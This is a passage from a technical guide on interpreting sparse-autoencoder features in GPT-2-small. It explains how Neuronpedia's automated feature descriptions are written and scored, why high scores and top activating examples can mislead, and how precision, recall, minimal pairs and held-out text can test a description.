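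4. Give the marked snippets to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short phrase that covers what the active tokens have in common.
5. Give the phrase to another language model, the scorer, and measure how well it can predict where the feature fires.

The GPT-2-small descriptions in this report are labelled `oai_token-act-pair`. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page traces the label to *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 paper in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Johnny Lin, who runs Neuronpedia, adapted their code to newer models and longer contexts. The explainer, the model that writes the description, sees each token paired with its activation, with activations scaled so that the highest is 10. Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 8, 2 and 0 on the words "many thanks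 for coming". The explainer would see the words paired with 0, 10, 2 and 0, and might answer "expressions of thanks".

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) made the format closer to ordinary text. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens between double angle brackets and the activation strengths listed after each snippet. The choice of snippets strongly affects how broad the resulting phrase is. The explainer will probably miss any pattern that spans more than 32 tokens.

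Paulo and colleagues put the cost of generating descriptions at $200 per million features. At that rate, describing all 24,576 features in one of Bloom's dictionaries would cost about $5. Having a person check a description costs much more than generating it, so a description is little evidence that anyone has looked at the feature carefully.

### What a Neuronpedia record contains

A record gives the description, the method label, the name of the explainer and, for some descriptions, a score. Features 336 and 2995 in Bloom's layer-8 dictionary each have two descriptions, all four written with `oai_token-act-pair`:

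| Feature | Description | Explainer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | "adjectives describing something in a positive light, likely related to appearances or qualities" | gpt-3.5-turbo | none shown |
| 336 | "words relating to 'best' or 'best practices.'" | gpt-4o-mini | none shown |
| 2995 | "pieces of code or structured text" | gpt-3.5-turbo | "No Scores" |
| 2995 | "structured data formats or code snippets" | gpt-4o-mini | "Avg Score: 89" |

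The two descriptions of feature 336 differ in how broad they make it. "Best" is a positive adjective, so both explainers may have been given much the same snippets, with gpt-3.5-turbo generalising from the word and gpt-4o-mini describing only the word. Of the two descriptions, only positive adjectives would predict that the feature fires on "a beautiful house". The highest logit weights that Neuronpedia lists for the feature fit neither description well. They are on word endings such as "iege" (1.29) and "poke" (1.04), which would follow the fragment "bes" in "besiege" and "bespoke" more naturally than the whole word "best". Running the encoder on a few sentences of each kind would be a better test than comparing the two descriptions.

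The wording of descriptions also adds uncertainty. "Words relating to 'best'" might include "better" and "good", or only phrases that contain "best". In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's neuron descriptions. They also point to descriptions such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which don't make clear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark.

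Changing only the explainer can completely change the content of a description. Neuronpedia has three `oai_token-act-pair` descriptions of feature 3553 in a layer-6 dictionary for Google's Gemma 2B. The gpt-4o-mini description is about economic agreements or negotiations, the gpt-4o description is about names of places, and the gpt-4-turbo description is about locations or proper nouns. The snippet beside all three appears to come from a citation of the journal *Science of the Total Environment*, but none of them mentions journals or citations.

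The two descriptions of feature 2995 are nearly the same. Their agreement is limited evidence that they are right, because two explainers given the same top snippets can make the same mistake. The feature's highest logit weights on Neuronpedia are all on closing curly braces, such as "})" (1.15) and "}}}" (1.12), so "code" may be right but too broad. "No Scores" beside the gpt-3.5-turbo description means that Neuronpedia stores no test of it, and it could be just as good as the description that scored 89.

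Some features have no description. Sometimes nobody has generated one, and a visitor to the feature's page can then request it. In other cases the feature never fired on Neuronpedia's text, so the explainer has no examples of it firing to work from. Feature 4096 in Bloom's layer-2 dictionary seems to be such a case, since Neuronpedia gives its density as 0.000% and reports no known activations. The page still lists promoted tokens, such as "anches" (0.78), because logit weights do not depend on whether the feature fires.

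A feature that does not fire on one body of text may fire on another. Paulo and colleagues ran a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of web text. In passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never fired. In passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, 5% never fired. Only 1% never fired on text closer to the training data, even in 256-token passages. Neuronpedia ran Bloom's dictionaries on the corpus they were trained on, with the same passage length, so a feature that never fires there is more likely to be dead.

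### Three ways to score a description

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring. The scorer reads the description and predicts the feature's activation on every token of some test snippets. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a_t and the predicted activations p_t:

r = Σ_t (a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √( Σ_t (a_t − ā)² × Σ_t (p_t − p̄)² )

The sums run over all tokens in all the snippets, and ā and p̄ are the averages over the same tokens. A perfect prediction gives r = 1, and a prediction unrelated to the truth gives about 0. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves r unchanged, so the scorer can use a scale of 0 to 10 whatever the feature's real range.

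Here are two snippets for the invented feature, with predictions based on "expressions of thanks":

| Token | True activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| many | 0 | 0 |
| thanks | 8 | 10 |
| for | 2 | 0 |
| coming | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| thankful | 0 | 6 |
| crowd | 0 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.79. The scorer predicted that the feature would fire on "thankful", but it did not. If the test had contained only "many thanks for coming", the same description would have scored 0.97. A description can therefore score higher just because the test leaves out texts on which it fails.

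Paulo and colleagues instead treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier. Because SAE features are so sparse, most of the variation in a feature's activation comes from whether it fires rather than how strongly. EleutherAI, the research group behind their software, therefore wants a description to identify most of the text that activates the feature (high recall) without covering text that doesn't (high precision).

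In detection, the scorer reads the description and a snippet without marks, and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the snippet carry marks, and the scorer judges whether those tokens fit the description. In activating snippets the marks are on tokens where the feature really fires, and in the others they are on tokens where it does not. Either test can use balanced accuracy:

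score = ½ × (TP / P + TN / N)

P is the number of activating snippets, and TP is how many of them the scorer accepts. N is the number of non-activating snippets, and TN is how many of them it rejects. A scorer that accepts 18 of 20 activating snippets and rejects 4 of 5 non-activating ones has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. A scorer that accepts everything would be right 80% of the time on that set, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5, the same as guessing.

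A description can score differently in detection and fuzzing, and the difference can show what it leaves out. Suppose a feature fires on "the" only in legal contracts, and its description is "the word 'the'". The description does well in fuzzing, because the marked word is "the" in activating snippets and a random word in the others. It does badly in detection, because nearly every snippet contains "the". The description "legal contracts" would do well in detection without identifying the token the feature fires on.

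Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements of 81 descriptions across 700 snippets. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two methods order the descriptions, was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B, using 100 snippets per feature, costs $676 with fuzzing, $3,600 with simulation when the scorer predicts all tokens at once, and $18,700 with simulation when it predicts them one by one. Predicting all tokens at once requires access to the scorer's internal probabilities, which the providers of leading closed models do not offer.

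### What the 89 measures

Neuronpedia displays a score of 89 for feature 2995 without naming the type of score. The best clue comes from Chen (2026), who downloaded the stored scores for 500 random features in the same layer-8 dictionary for *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. These were fuzzing scores from 1,001 runs, with no simulation scores among them. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page defines the fuzzing score as the balanced accuracy described above. The 89 is most likely an average fuzzing score of 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. It is almost certainly not a correlation of 0.89, and it does not mean that the description covers 89% of the feature's activations.

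The average displayed score in Chen's sample was 0.845, so 89 (0.89) is a little above average for this dictionary. It is also less precise than it looks, because the stored runs that Chen examined used 20 activating and 5 non-activating snippets, not the 100 of each that Neuronpedia describes. In those runs, each activating snippet was worth 2.5 points and each non-activating one 10.

A single run could then score 87.5 or 90 but not 89. Most features in Chen's sample had two runs, one by gemini-2.0-flash and one by llama-3.1-70b-instruct, and scores of 87.5 and 90 would average 88.75, which rounds to 89. If one of the two scorers had misjudged one more non-activating snippet, the average would have been about 84. A difference of a few points between two features is therefore no reason to trust one description more than the other.

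### High-scoring descriptions that fail

Huang and colleagues tested whether high-scoring descriptions are accurate on new text. They took 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Neurons with scores that high made up the top 0.6% of OpenAI's collection. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered that text.

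The neurons fired on only 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence, but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. The researchers advise against relying on the descriptions because they were wrong so often.

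Within this sample, simulation scores and F1 scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.1). Part of the reason may be that every simulation score was between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to compare with F1. Huang and colleagues also show how a bad description can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score came from ten snippets, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000". If one snippet in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the random five does is about 0.5%, so the test will almost never expose the error.

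The same problem affects feature 2995. Random web text seldom contains code, so a scorer can reject the non-activating snippets using either "code" or "closing curly braces" as the description. To separate the two descriptions, a test would need snippets of code in which the feature does not fire.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the described neurons affect the model's output as their descriptions imply. For example, if a set of neurons represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". The researchers ran these tests on tasks involving numbers, verb tense, places and times. They replaced the activations of the neurons whose descriptions scored best for the concept, and compared the effect with that of doing the same to an equal number of random neurons.

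On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. Neurons described as responding to numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by measuring which ones fired on the relevant tokens. Replacing every neuron in the MLP layers had strong effects, so those layers did contain the relevant information. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in the expected way.

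The interventional result may not carry over to Bloom's features, because these neurons belong to a model about twelve times the size of GPT-2-small and an SAE feature is supposed to be cleaner than a neuron. The test on new text is more relevant, since the descriptions of features 336 and 2995 come from a modified version of the same method.

### Good scores from random components

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each SAE and to score the descriptions by fuzzing. In many settings the scores for the random models were close to those for the trained ones, and at 6.9 billion parameters the two sets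 of scores overlapped.

This is probably because even a random network gives each token its own vector. If "Heath" always enters the network as the same vector, an SAE can find a feature for it, and the description "the word 'Heath'" will be accurate. In a control, Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving a token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

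Features in the random models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens. A good score for a description such as "the word 'Heath'" is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything. A good score for a description that depends on context, such as one about apologies in different wordings, is probably stronger evidence. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia models, so the overlap at 6.9 billion parameters may overstate the problem for a model the size of GPT-2-small. However, the random-weight control by Gerasimov and colleagues showed that the problem does arise in GPT-2.

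Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted what the SAE could learn. Their main baseline starts with random decoder directions and keeps each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point throughout training. They used Gemma 2 2B and scored 200 features per SAE by a form of detection. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each feature from up to 15 top snippets, then judged 50 activating and 50 non-activating snippets. The headline scores were 0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. For the BatchTopK design, they were 0.88 and 0.90.

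The baseline is less random than it appears from those numbers. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each decoder direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder can learn freely. Detection measures only when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. A second baseline fixed the encoder vectors at random values and let the decoder learn. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, a much weaker result. The comparison therefore shows that features can get good description scores even when training barely moves their decoder directions. It is weaker evidence that random firing patterns would usually score well.

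### Passing the test without the description

A scorer may even do well without using the description, and Chen found that the stored fuzzing tests for Bloom's layer-8 dictionary make this easy. Neuronpedia's activating snippets are usually 17 tokens long, cut so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth token. In the sample of 500 features, 91.3% of the activating snippets had this form. The ninth token is almost always marked in those snippets and almost never marked in the non-activating ones.

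Chen wrote a rule that uses neither the description nor the text and accepts a snippet only if its ninth token is marked. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models whose scores Neuronpedia stores. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, because non-activating snippets had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

The stored runs do not include the marks' positions, so Chen reconstructed the positions from the scoring software, inferring which version Neuronpedia used. If the marks in the non-activating snippets were instead placed at random, the ninth-token rule would average 0.880 and would no longer clearly beat the language models. The counting rule does not depend on the positions, so it shows that the test is weak either way.

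It is unclear whether the scorers used the number of marks as a shortcut. In the first 50 features, only 16 snippets per scorer had a mark on the ninth token when the right answer was no, or lacked one when it was yes. The language models mostly got these right, which suggests that they were reading the description. But 16 cases are too few to be sure, and the scorers did somewhat better on features where counting the marks also worked well.

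Simulation scores have similar problems. Predicting an activation of 1 on the ninth token and 0 everywhere else gave an average correlation of 0.732 on the GPT-2-small snippets. In OpenAI's GPT-2 XL data, the five snippets with the highest activations come first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else scored 0.227 across 400 neurons, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it could not have used it. But predictions can evidently score fairly well by separating active snippets from random ones, without identifying the right tokens within them.

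To remove the position cue, Chen cut new 64-token snippets from OpenWebText with the strongest activation at a random position. A commercial model called Jev, which chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, scored 0.331 in simulation across 49 features, down from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets. It scored 0.013 when the descriptions were swapped between features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with the wrong ones. The new snippets also differ from Neuronpedia's in length and in the mix of active and inactive text, so the removed cue may not account for the whole drop. The features ranked in a fairly similar order by score on both sets of snippets, with a rank correlation of 0.732.

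### What a high score supports

Descriptions of Bloom's layer-8 features are informative. In Chen's detection test on 50 of them, which used unmarked snippets, Jev had a balanced accuracy of 0.803 with the right descriptions and 0.504 with shuffled ones. A high score for one description is therefore reasonable evidence that it helps to separate text on which the feature fires from ordinary text on which it does not. Feature 2995's score makes it likely that the feature has something to do with code or structured text. The score does not establish how much of the feature's activity the description covers, or whether GPT-2-small uses the feature to predict anything.

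A low score is harder to interpret because, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, the score depends on both the quality of the description and the interpretability of the feature. A clear feature with a badly worded description can score as low as a feature with no simple meaning, so it is worth trying a better description before concluding that the feature is uninterpretable.

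Standard scores are also a poor way to choose between two descriptions of the same feature. When Chen split a set of test snippets in half, the best description differed between the two halves for 25% to 31% of features. More random snippets would help only slowly with feature 336, because "positive adjectives" and "best" lead to the same answer on most of them. A better test would directly compare the feature's activations on sentences where the two descriptions lead to different answers, such as ones with "beautiful" or "excellent" but no "best".

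Leaving out the start-of-text token can invalidate such a comparison. Chen's values for Neuronpedia's snippets had a median correlation of 0.978 with the published ones when the token was included, but only 0.082 when it was left out. GPT-2-small produces an unusually large vector at the first position, so without the token, the first real word gets that vector and most of the SAE's activation.

### Newer ways of writing descriptions

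Several newer methods give the explainer something other than marked text. EleutherAI has included in the explainer's prompt the tokens that a feature promotes, and Neuronpedia has a method called `np_max-act-logits`, whose name suggests that it does the same. The choice of method can considerably change a description's style. On Neuronpedia, gemini-2.0-flash described one feature of a Gemma 2 2B transcoder, a relative of the SAE, as "words related to evaluating effectiveness, particularly using scoring systems" under the older method and as "score" under the newer one. Other researchers have built agents that propose a description, test it on new text and revise it.

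In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe features without using example texts. They add a feature's decoder direction to the internal activations of a Gemma 3 model that they trained to answer with a description. The training examples are Neuronpedia descriptions that another language model judged specific and well supported. With the largest model, the new descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% to 56% of unseen features sampled from across an early-layer dictionary. Agreement was about 25% at the latest layer tested, and lower still with the smallest model.

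A description that agrees with Neuronpedia's can still be wrong, since Neuronpedia's descriptions are themselves guesses from text. The method has also been tried only on Gemma models. Meng and colleagues can transfer it between models with an adapter that maps one model's activations to another's, but they trained the adapters on pairs of models that share a tokenizer, and GPT-2-small and Gemma use different tokenizers.

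## What activating examples show

One way to check a description of a feature is to read text on which the feature fires. Most feature pages show the snippets on which it fires most strongly. These snippets are useful for forming ideas about what the feature represents, but they are a poor test of those ideas because they leave out weaker activations and any text that fits the description but doesn't activate the feature.

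### Making a top-k list

To make a top-k list, a program runs each passage of a corpus through GPT-2-small and the SAE and records the feature's highest activation in that passage. It then keeps the k passages with the highest values, usually trimming each to a few tokens on either side of the strongest activation.

Ranking passages by their maximum activation prevents one repetitive passage from taking several places in the list of top examples. Suppose a feature for thanks has an activation of 8 on "thanks" in "many thanks for coming", 7.5, 7 and 7 on the three uses of the word in "thanks, thanks and thanks again", and 3 on "grateful" in "we are grateful". The top-2 list contains the first two passages. If the program ranked single tokens instead, the second passage would take three of the first four places. Even with one maximum per passage, the list can include two passages from the same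 article or two copies of the same text.

The open-source tool *SAEDashboard* produces pages of activating examples for any SAE in the SAELens library. Neuronpedia also lets visitors run their own text through a feature, which is useful for the tests described below.

### Reading the list

Interpreting activating examples starts with the token that has the highest activation in each snippet. If it is always the same word, the feature may respond to that word everywhere or only in certain contexts. The examples alone don't show which, because they leave out uses of the word where the feature is inactive.

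The cause of a feature's activation on a token lies in that token or earlier in the text, possibly much earlier. Neuronpedia's usual 17-token snippets show only eight tokens before the one with the strongest activation. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Tian, Tian and Hu cut examples to ten tokens on each side of the token where the feature fired, and many features no longer fired on their own examples. A snippet that seems to have nothing in common with the others may make sense once the reader sees the full passage.

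The text after the firing token can't have caused the activation, since activations in GPT-2-small depend only on the current token and those before it. One description of feature 336 in the layer-8 dictionary mentions "best practices", but when the feature fires on "best", the word "practices" has no effect on the activation. Earlier words may have made "practices" likely, and the feature may help to predict it. If most snippets continue the same way, that is a reason to look at the feature's effect on the output.

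Duplicates make a list of activating examples look like stronger evidence than it is. Twenty copies of one newsletter footer amount to a single example, so it helps to group near-identical snippets and count the groups.

The first position of a passage causes a different problem because GPT-2-small's vector there is unusually large, so a list of examples that includes it can fill up with whatever words began the passages. The signs are very high activations on unrelated words, all at that position. The problem is hard to detect from density. First positions make up 0.78% of all tokens in 128-token passages, so a feature that fired on every one of them and nowhere else would have an unremarkable density. The usual remedy is to discard that position, as Paulo and colleagues did when describing features of Gemma SAEs, after hearing that the SAEs' training had left out the start-of-text token.

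### How little of the activity a list covers

Feature 2955 in Bloom's layer-9 dictionary has two descriptions on Neuronpedia, "step-by-step instructions or tutorials" and "instructions related to step-by-step processes". Its density, the share of tokens it fires on, is 0.983%. Neuronpedia ran the dictionary on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or 3,145,728 tokens in total. If it measured the density on the same passages, the feature fired on about 30,900 tokens, and a top-20 list would show 0.06% of them.

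A top-20 list covers a larger share of the firing tokens for rarer features. The layer-0 feature for "Heath" has a density of 0.016%, or about 500 firing tokens, so a top-20 list would cover about 4% of them.

The 20 snippets for feature 2955 are its strongest activations, so even if all of them were about instructions, they wouldn't show how much of the feature's activity fits that description. If they were a random sample of its activity, a reader could be 95% confident that at least 86% of it fits.

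Neuronpedia's page for feature 2955 shows "No Known Activations" even though the feature has a density of nearly 1%, so the message alone doesn't mean that a feature is dead. The only way to see examples then is to run the dictionary on some text.

### Patterns that depend on the corpus

The examples that most strongly activate a feature or neuron can share a clear pattern that disappears on other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, a Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a document or a business card.

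The researchers then looked at more neurons, using 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those chosen at random. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

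The result for random directions is more worrying, because nothing in BERT's training gave those directions a meaning, yet their lists were as readable as those of the neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar vectors, so that the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the pattern changes with the corpus.

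Unusual sentences added to the effect. On the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the top lists, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in 56 lists. But the patterns remained after the researchers removed these outliers. The annotators also varied widely in what they reported. One found patterns in 56% of the directions, while another recorded 1.6 patterns per direction.

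The problem may be milder for SAE features. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, while an SAE's training pushes each feature to zero on most tokens, so even a weak activation is somewhat selective. The BERT experiment also used one vector for a whole sentence instead of one per token. But the near-random baselines that Korznikov and colleagues trained had almost the same description scores as ordinary SAEs, so readable examples remain weak evidence that a feature is special.

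Neuronpedia's examples for Bloom's dictionaries all come from OpenWebText. If a feature's top examples are all about American politics, the feature might respond to something broader that appears mostly in political news in this corpus.

### Strong activations and weak ones

Top examples can also mislead within a single corpus. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples for the language model that writes descriptions: the top examples, a random sample of activating examples, and a sample spread evenly over ten activation levels. They tested the descriptions of more than 500 features on 100 non-activating snippets and 100 activating ones, ten from each level.

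Descriptions based on top examples were better at excluding text where the feature did not fire than those based on a wider sample, but they missed more of the text where it did, especially where it fired weakly, and scored lower overall. For one feature, the top examples led to a description about buffers that separate or protect things. The wider sample also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. The narrow description scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, while the wider one scored 0.95 and 0.93.

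For another feature, the wider sample gave a worse description. From the top examples, the explainer produced a description about food and events involving food, which scored 0.89 in both fuzzing and detection. From random examples, it produced a vague one about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection. It makes sense to form a hypothesis from the strongest examples and then check how well it holds for progressively weaker ones.

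For feature 2955, this check would mean sorting the 30,900 or so firing tokens by activation, dividing them into ten groups of about 3,090, and reading ten random examples from each. All of the top 20 would fall within the top 1% of the highest group. Here is what the results might look like for an invented feature:

| Groups | Average activation | Examples that fit the description |
|---|---|---|
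| Highest two | 10 | 100% |
| Next three | 4 | 80% |
| Lowest five | 1 | 30% |

The description fits 59% of the examples across all ten groups, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points at this sample size. A reader who saw only the top 20 examples would think it always fits.

One objection is that this gives weak activations too much importance. A token with an activation of 10 receives ten times as much of the feature's decoder direction as a token with an activation of 1. If each example is weighted by its activation, the description fits 84% of the invented feature's activity. The 59% figure is more relevant to using the feature to detect a concept, and the 84% figure to understanding what the feature mostly adds to the residual stream.

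Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Monosemanticity* that it matters most to interpret a feature's large activations correctly, because these affect the model's predictions more. In their one-layer model, a feature's effect on the logits is close to proportional to its activation, but they acknowledge that there is no watertight argument for deeper models. In GPT-2-small, a layer-9 feature's output passes through three more blocks, any of which could respond to a weak activation or fail to respond to a strong one.

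Weak activations are far more common than strong ones. The post *quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity* looks at features from a larger Anthropic model and finds that their meaning seems reliable only above roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which few of their activations reach. It suggests two reasons why features become less specific at weaker activations. The strength of an activation may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or a feature may fire strongly on central examples of a concept and weakly on related ideas. Under either explanation, a description based only on strong activations leaves out information that the weak ones carry.

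Tests that only check whether a feature fires can miss this kind of error. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) used 80 artificial features with known behaviour and wrote two descriptions of each. Both gave the right trigger, but one swapped the cases that cause strong and moderate activations. Yes-or-no and fuzzing-style tests scored the correct description higher for at most 22 features. A test based on rough activation levels did so for 67, and the paper's DAME method did so for all 80.

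### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a feature matches a concept. Precision is how often the concept is present when the feature fires, and recall is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. The 59% in the invented example is a precision. Some papers call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity".

These definitions treat the feature as a detector of the concept. The scoring methods in the previous section treat the description as a detector of the feature's activity, which swaps precision and recall. For example, Huang and colleagues were measuring recall in the sense used here when they found that neurons often failed to fire on strings that fit their descriptions.

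Precision depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a concept is present in 2% of contexts, and a feature fires in 60% of those and in 0.5% of the rest. In 10,000 contexts, the counts are:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 120 | 49 | 169 |
| Feature does not fire | 80 | 9,751 | 9,831 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is 120/200 = 0.60, and precision is 120/169 = 0.71. If a researcher tests the same feature on 100 contexts with the concept and 100 without it, the feature should fire on 60 of the first group and 0.5 of the second, which gives a precision of 60/60.5, or about 0.99. Precision is higher only because the balanced test set leaves out most of the contexts in which the feature fires without the concept.

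In general, if b is the share of contexts that contain the concept, r is the recall and f is the rate at which the feature fires on other contexts:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

For a concept present in only 0.13% of contexts, the same r and f give a precision of about 0.14, so about six of every seven activations would be on something else. A balanced test would still give a precision of 0.99.

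The formula can convert a balanced result into a realistic one only if f is accurate. If the true false-positive rate is 0.5%, a test with 100 negative contexts has a 61% chance of containing no false positives, and the researcher would report perfect precision. An easier way to estimate precision is to take a random sample of the feature's activations from ordinary text, as in the ten-group method, and count how many fit.

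Measuring recall requires a different sample, because the researcher has to find examples of the concept without using the feature. If 2% of contexts contain the concept, finding 100 examples would take about 5,000 random contexts. Searching for keywords is quicker, but it finds only the obvious cases, where recall may be higher than average.

### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues measured both kinds of error for a feature that responds to Arabic script. It came from an SAE with 4,096 features, trained on a one-layer model's MLP. Arabic letters have their own range of character codes, so a program could label millions of tokens without anyone having to read them. For each piece of text s, the program estimated this score:

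log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

The score is positive if s is more probable in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where the activation was above 5.

Only 0.13% of tokens are in Arabic script, so these percentages understate how selective the feature is. For 81% of its activations to fall on Arabic script, the feature has to be about 3,300 times as likely to fire on an Arabic-script token as on any other token. Even the weakest activations were about 250 times as likely on an Arabic-script token, although three-quarters of them were on other text.

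The feature's recall was lower. In a set of random examples, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", and a second Arabic-script feature fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer split a letter into two tokens, the main feature usually fired only on the second, while a third feature fired on the first. Absorption can cause such gaps, and the top examples would not have revealed them. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the program's score, with negative scores set to zero, was 0.74, which reflects both precision and recall.

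A labelling program also makes mistakes. The same researchers studied a feature for DNA sequences with a program that searched for strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The program missed sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or missing bases, although the feature fired on them. Counting those as false positives would have underestimated the feature's precision, so it is worth reading some of the cases where the program's label doesn't match the feature's activation.

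Bricken and colleagues chose features because they were easy to test in this way, and they note that a concept such as text about fantasy games would be much harder to define in a program. Some GPT-2-small features are also suitable for this test. Feature 2995 in the layer-8 dictionary promotes closing curly braces, and a program can easily find every token just before one. The program could then measure how often the feature fires on those tokens and how often it fires elsewhere in code.

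### Minimal pairs and near misses

For most concepts, a person has to write the test sentences. A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one respect, so that a difference in activation is probably due to that respect. For feature 2955, some useful pairs would be:

| First text | Second text | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
| "To reset the router, hold the button" | "When she reset the router, she held the button" | Instructions or a story about the same actions |
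| "Step 3: drain the pasta" | "Yesterday: drain the pasta" | Whether a step label matters |
| "I watched a tutorial about knots" | "I watched a documentary about knots" | Whether the word "tutorial" is enough |
| "Her philosophy tutorial starts at noon" | "Her philosophy lecture starts at noon" | Whether "tutorial" in the sense of a class is enough |

The difference has to come at or before the token where the researcher compares activations. In the first pair, the comparison could be on "button", which is the same token in both texts. Longer passages with natural opening sentences are better than isolated phrases, because a feature may need more context before it fires. One pair can fail because of an odd word choice, so a dozen or more pairs per question would be safer. It also helps to write down the expected result before running the pairs.

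The fourth pair includes a near miss, a text that resembles the concept but doesn't fit it. Random snippets are seldom close enough to be near misses, so Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for harder negatives among texts that activate features with similar decoder directions.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, automatically collect sentences that are similar to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They report that existing descriptions tend to be too broad and to miss that some features respond to several unrelated things. *SAGE* (2025) addresses the second problem with an agent that tests and refines several hypotheses about a feature at once.

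Near misses are rare in ordinary text, so the results are a poor measure of overall precision. A feature that fires on half of all near misses could still have 95% precision on ordinary text. The test is meant to determine which description is correct.

A feature sometimes responds to something much simpler than its description suggests. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that fire more on text in which a model reasons through a problem than on other text. They inserted a few of the tokens associated with each feature into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, according to the abstract published as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

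For the features that depended more on context, the researchers had a language model look for counterexamples. It found texts that activated the features but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate them. The first kind counts against a feature's precision and the second against its recall. The insertion test would be easy to repeat on feature 2955 by adding "Step" or "tutorial" to sentences that have nothing to do with instructions.

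### Held-out text

A description will usually fit the examples that suggested it, so a fairer test uses held-out text, which nobody looked at while forming the hypothesis. The simplest method is to split the corpus in two, write the description from one half and measure precision on the other. Passages from the same document should go into the same half, as should copies of the same text. Otherwise the test set will repeat examples that the researcher has already seen.

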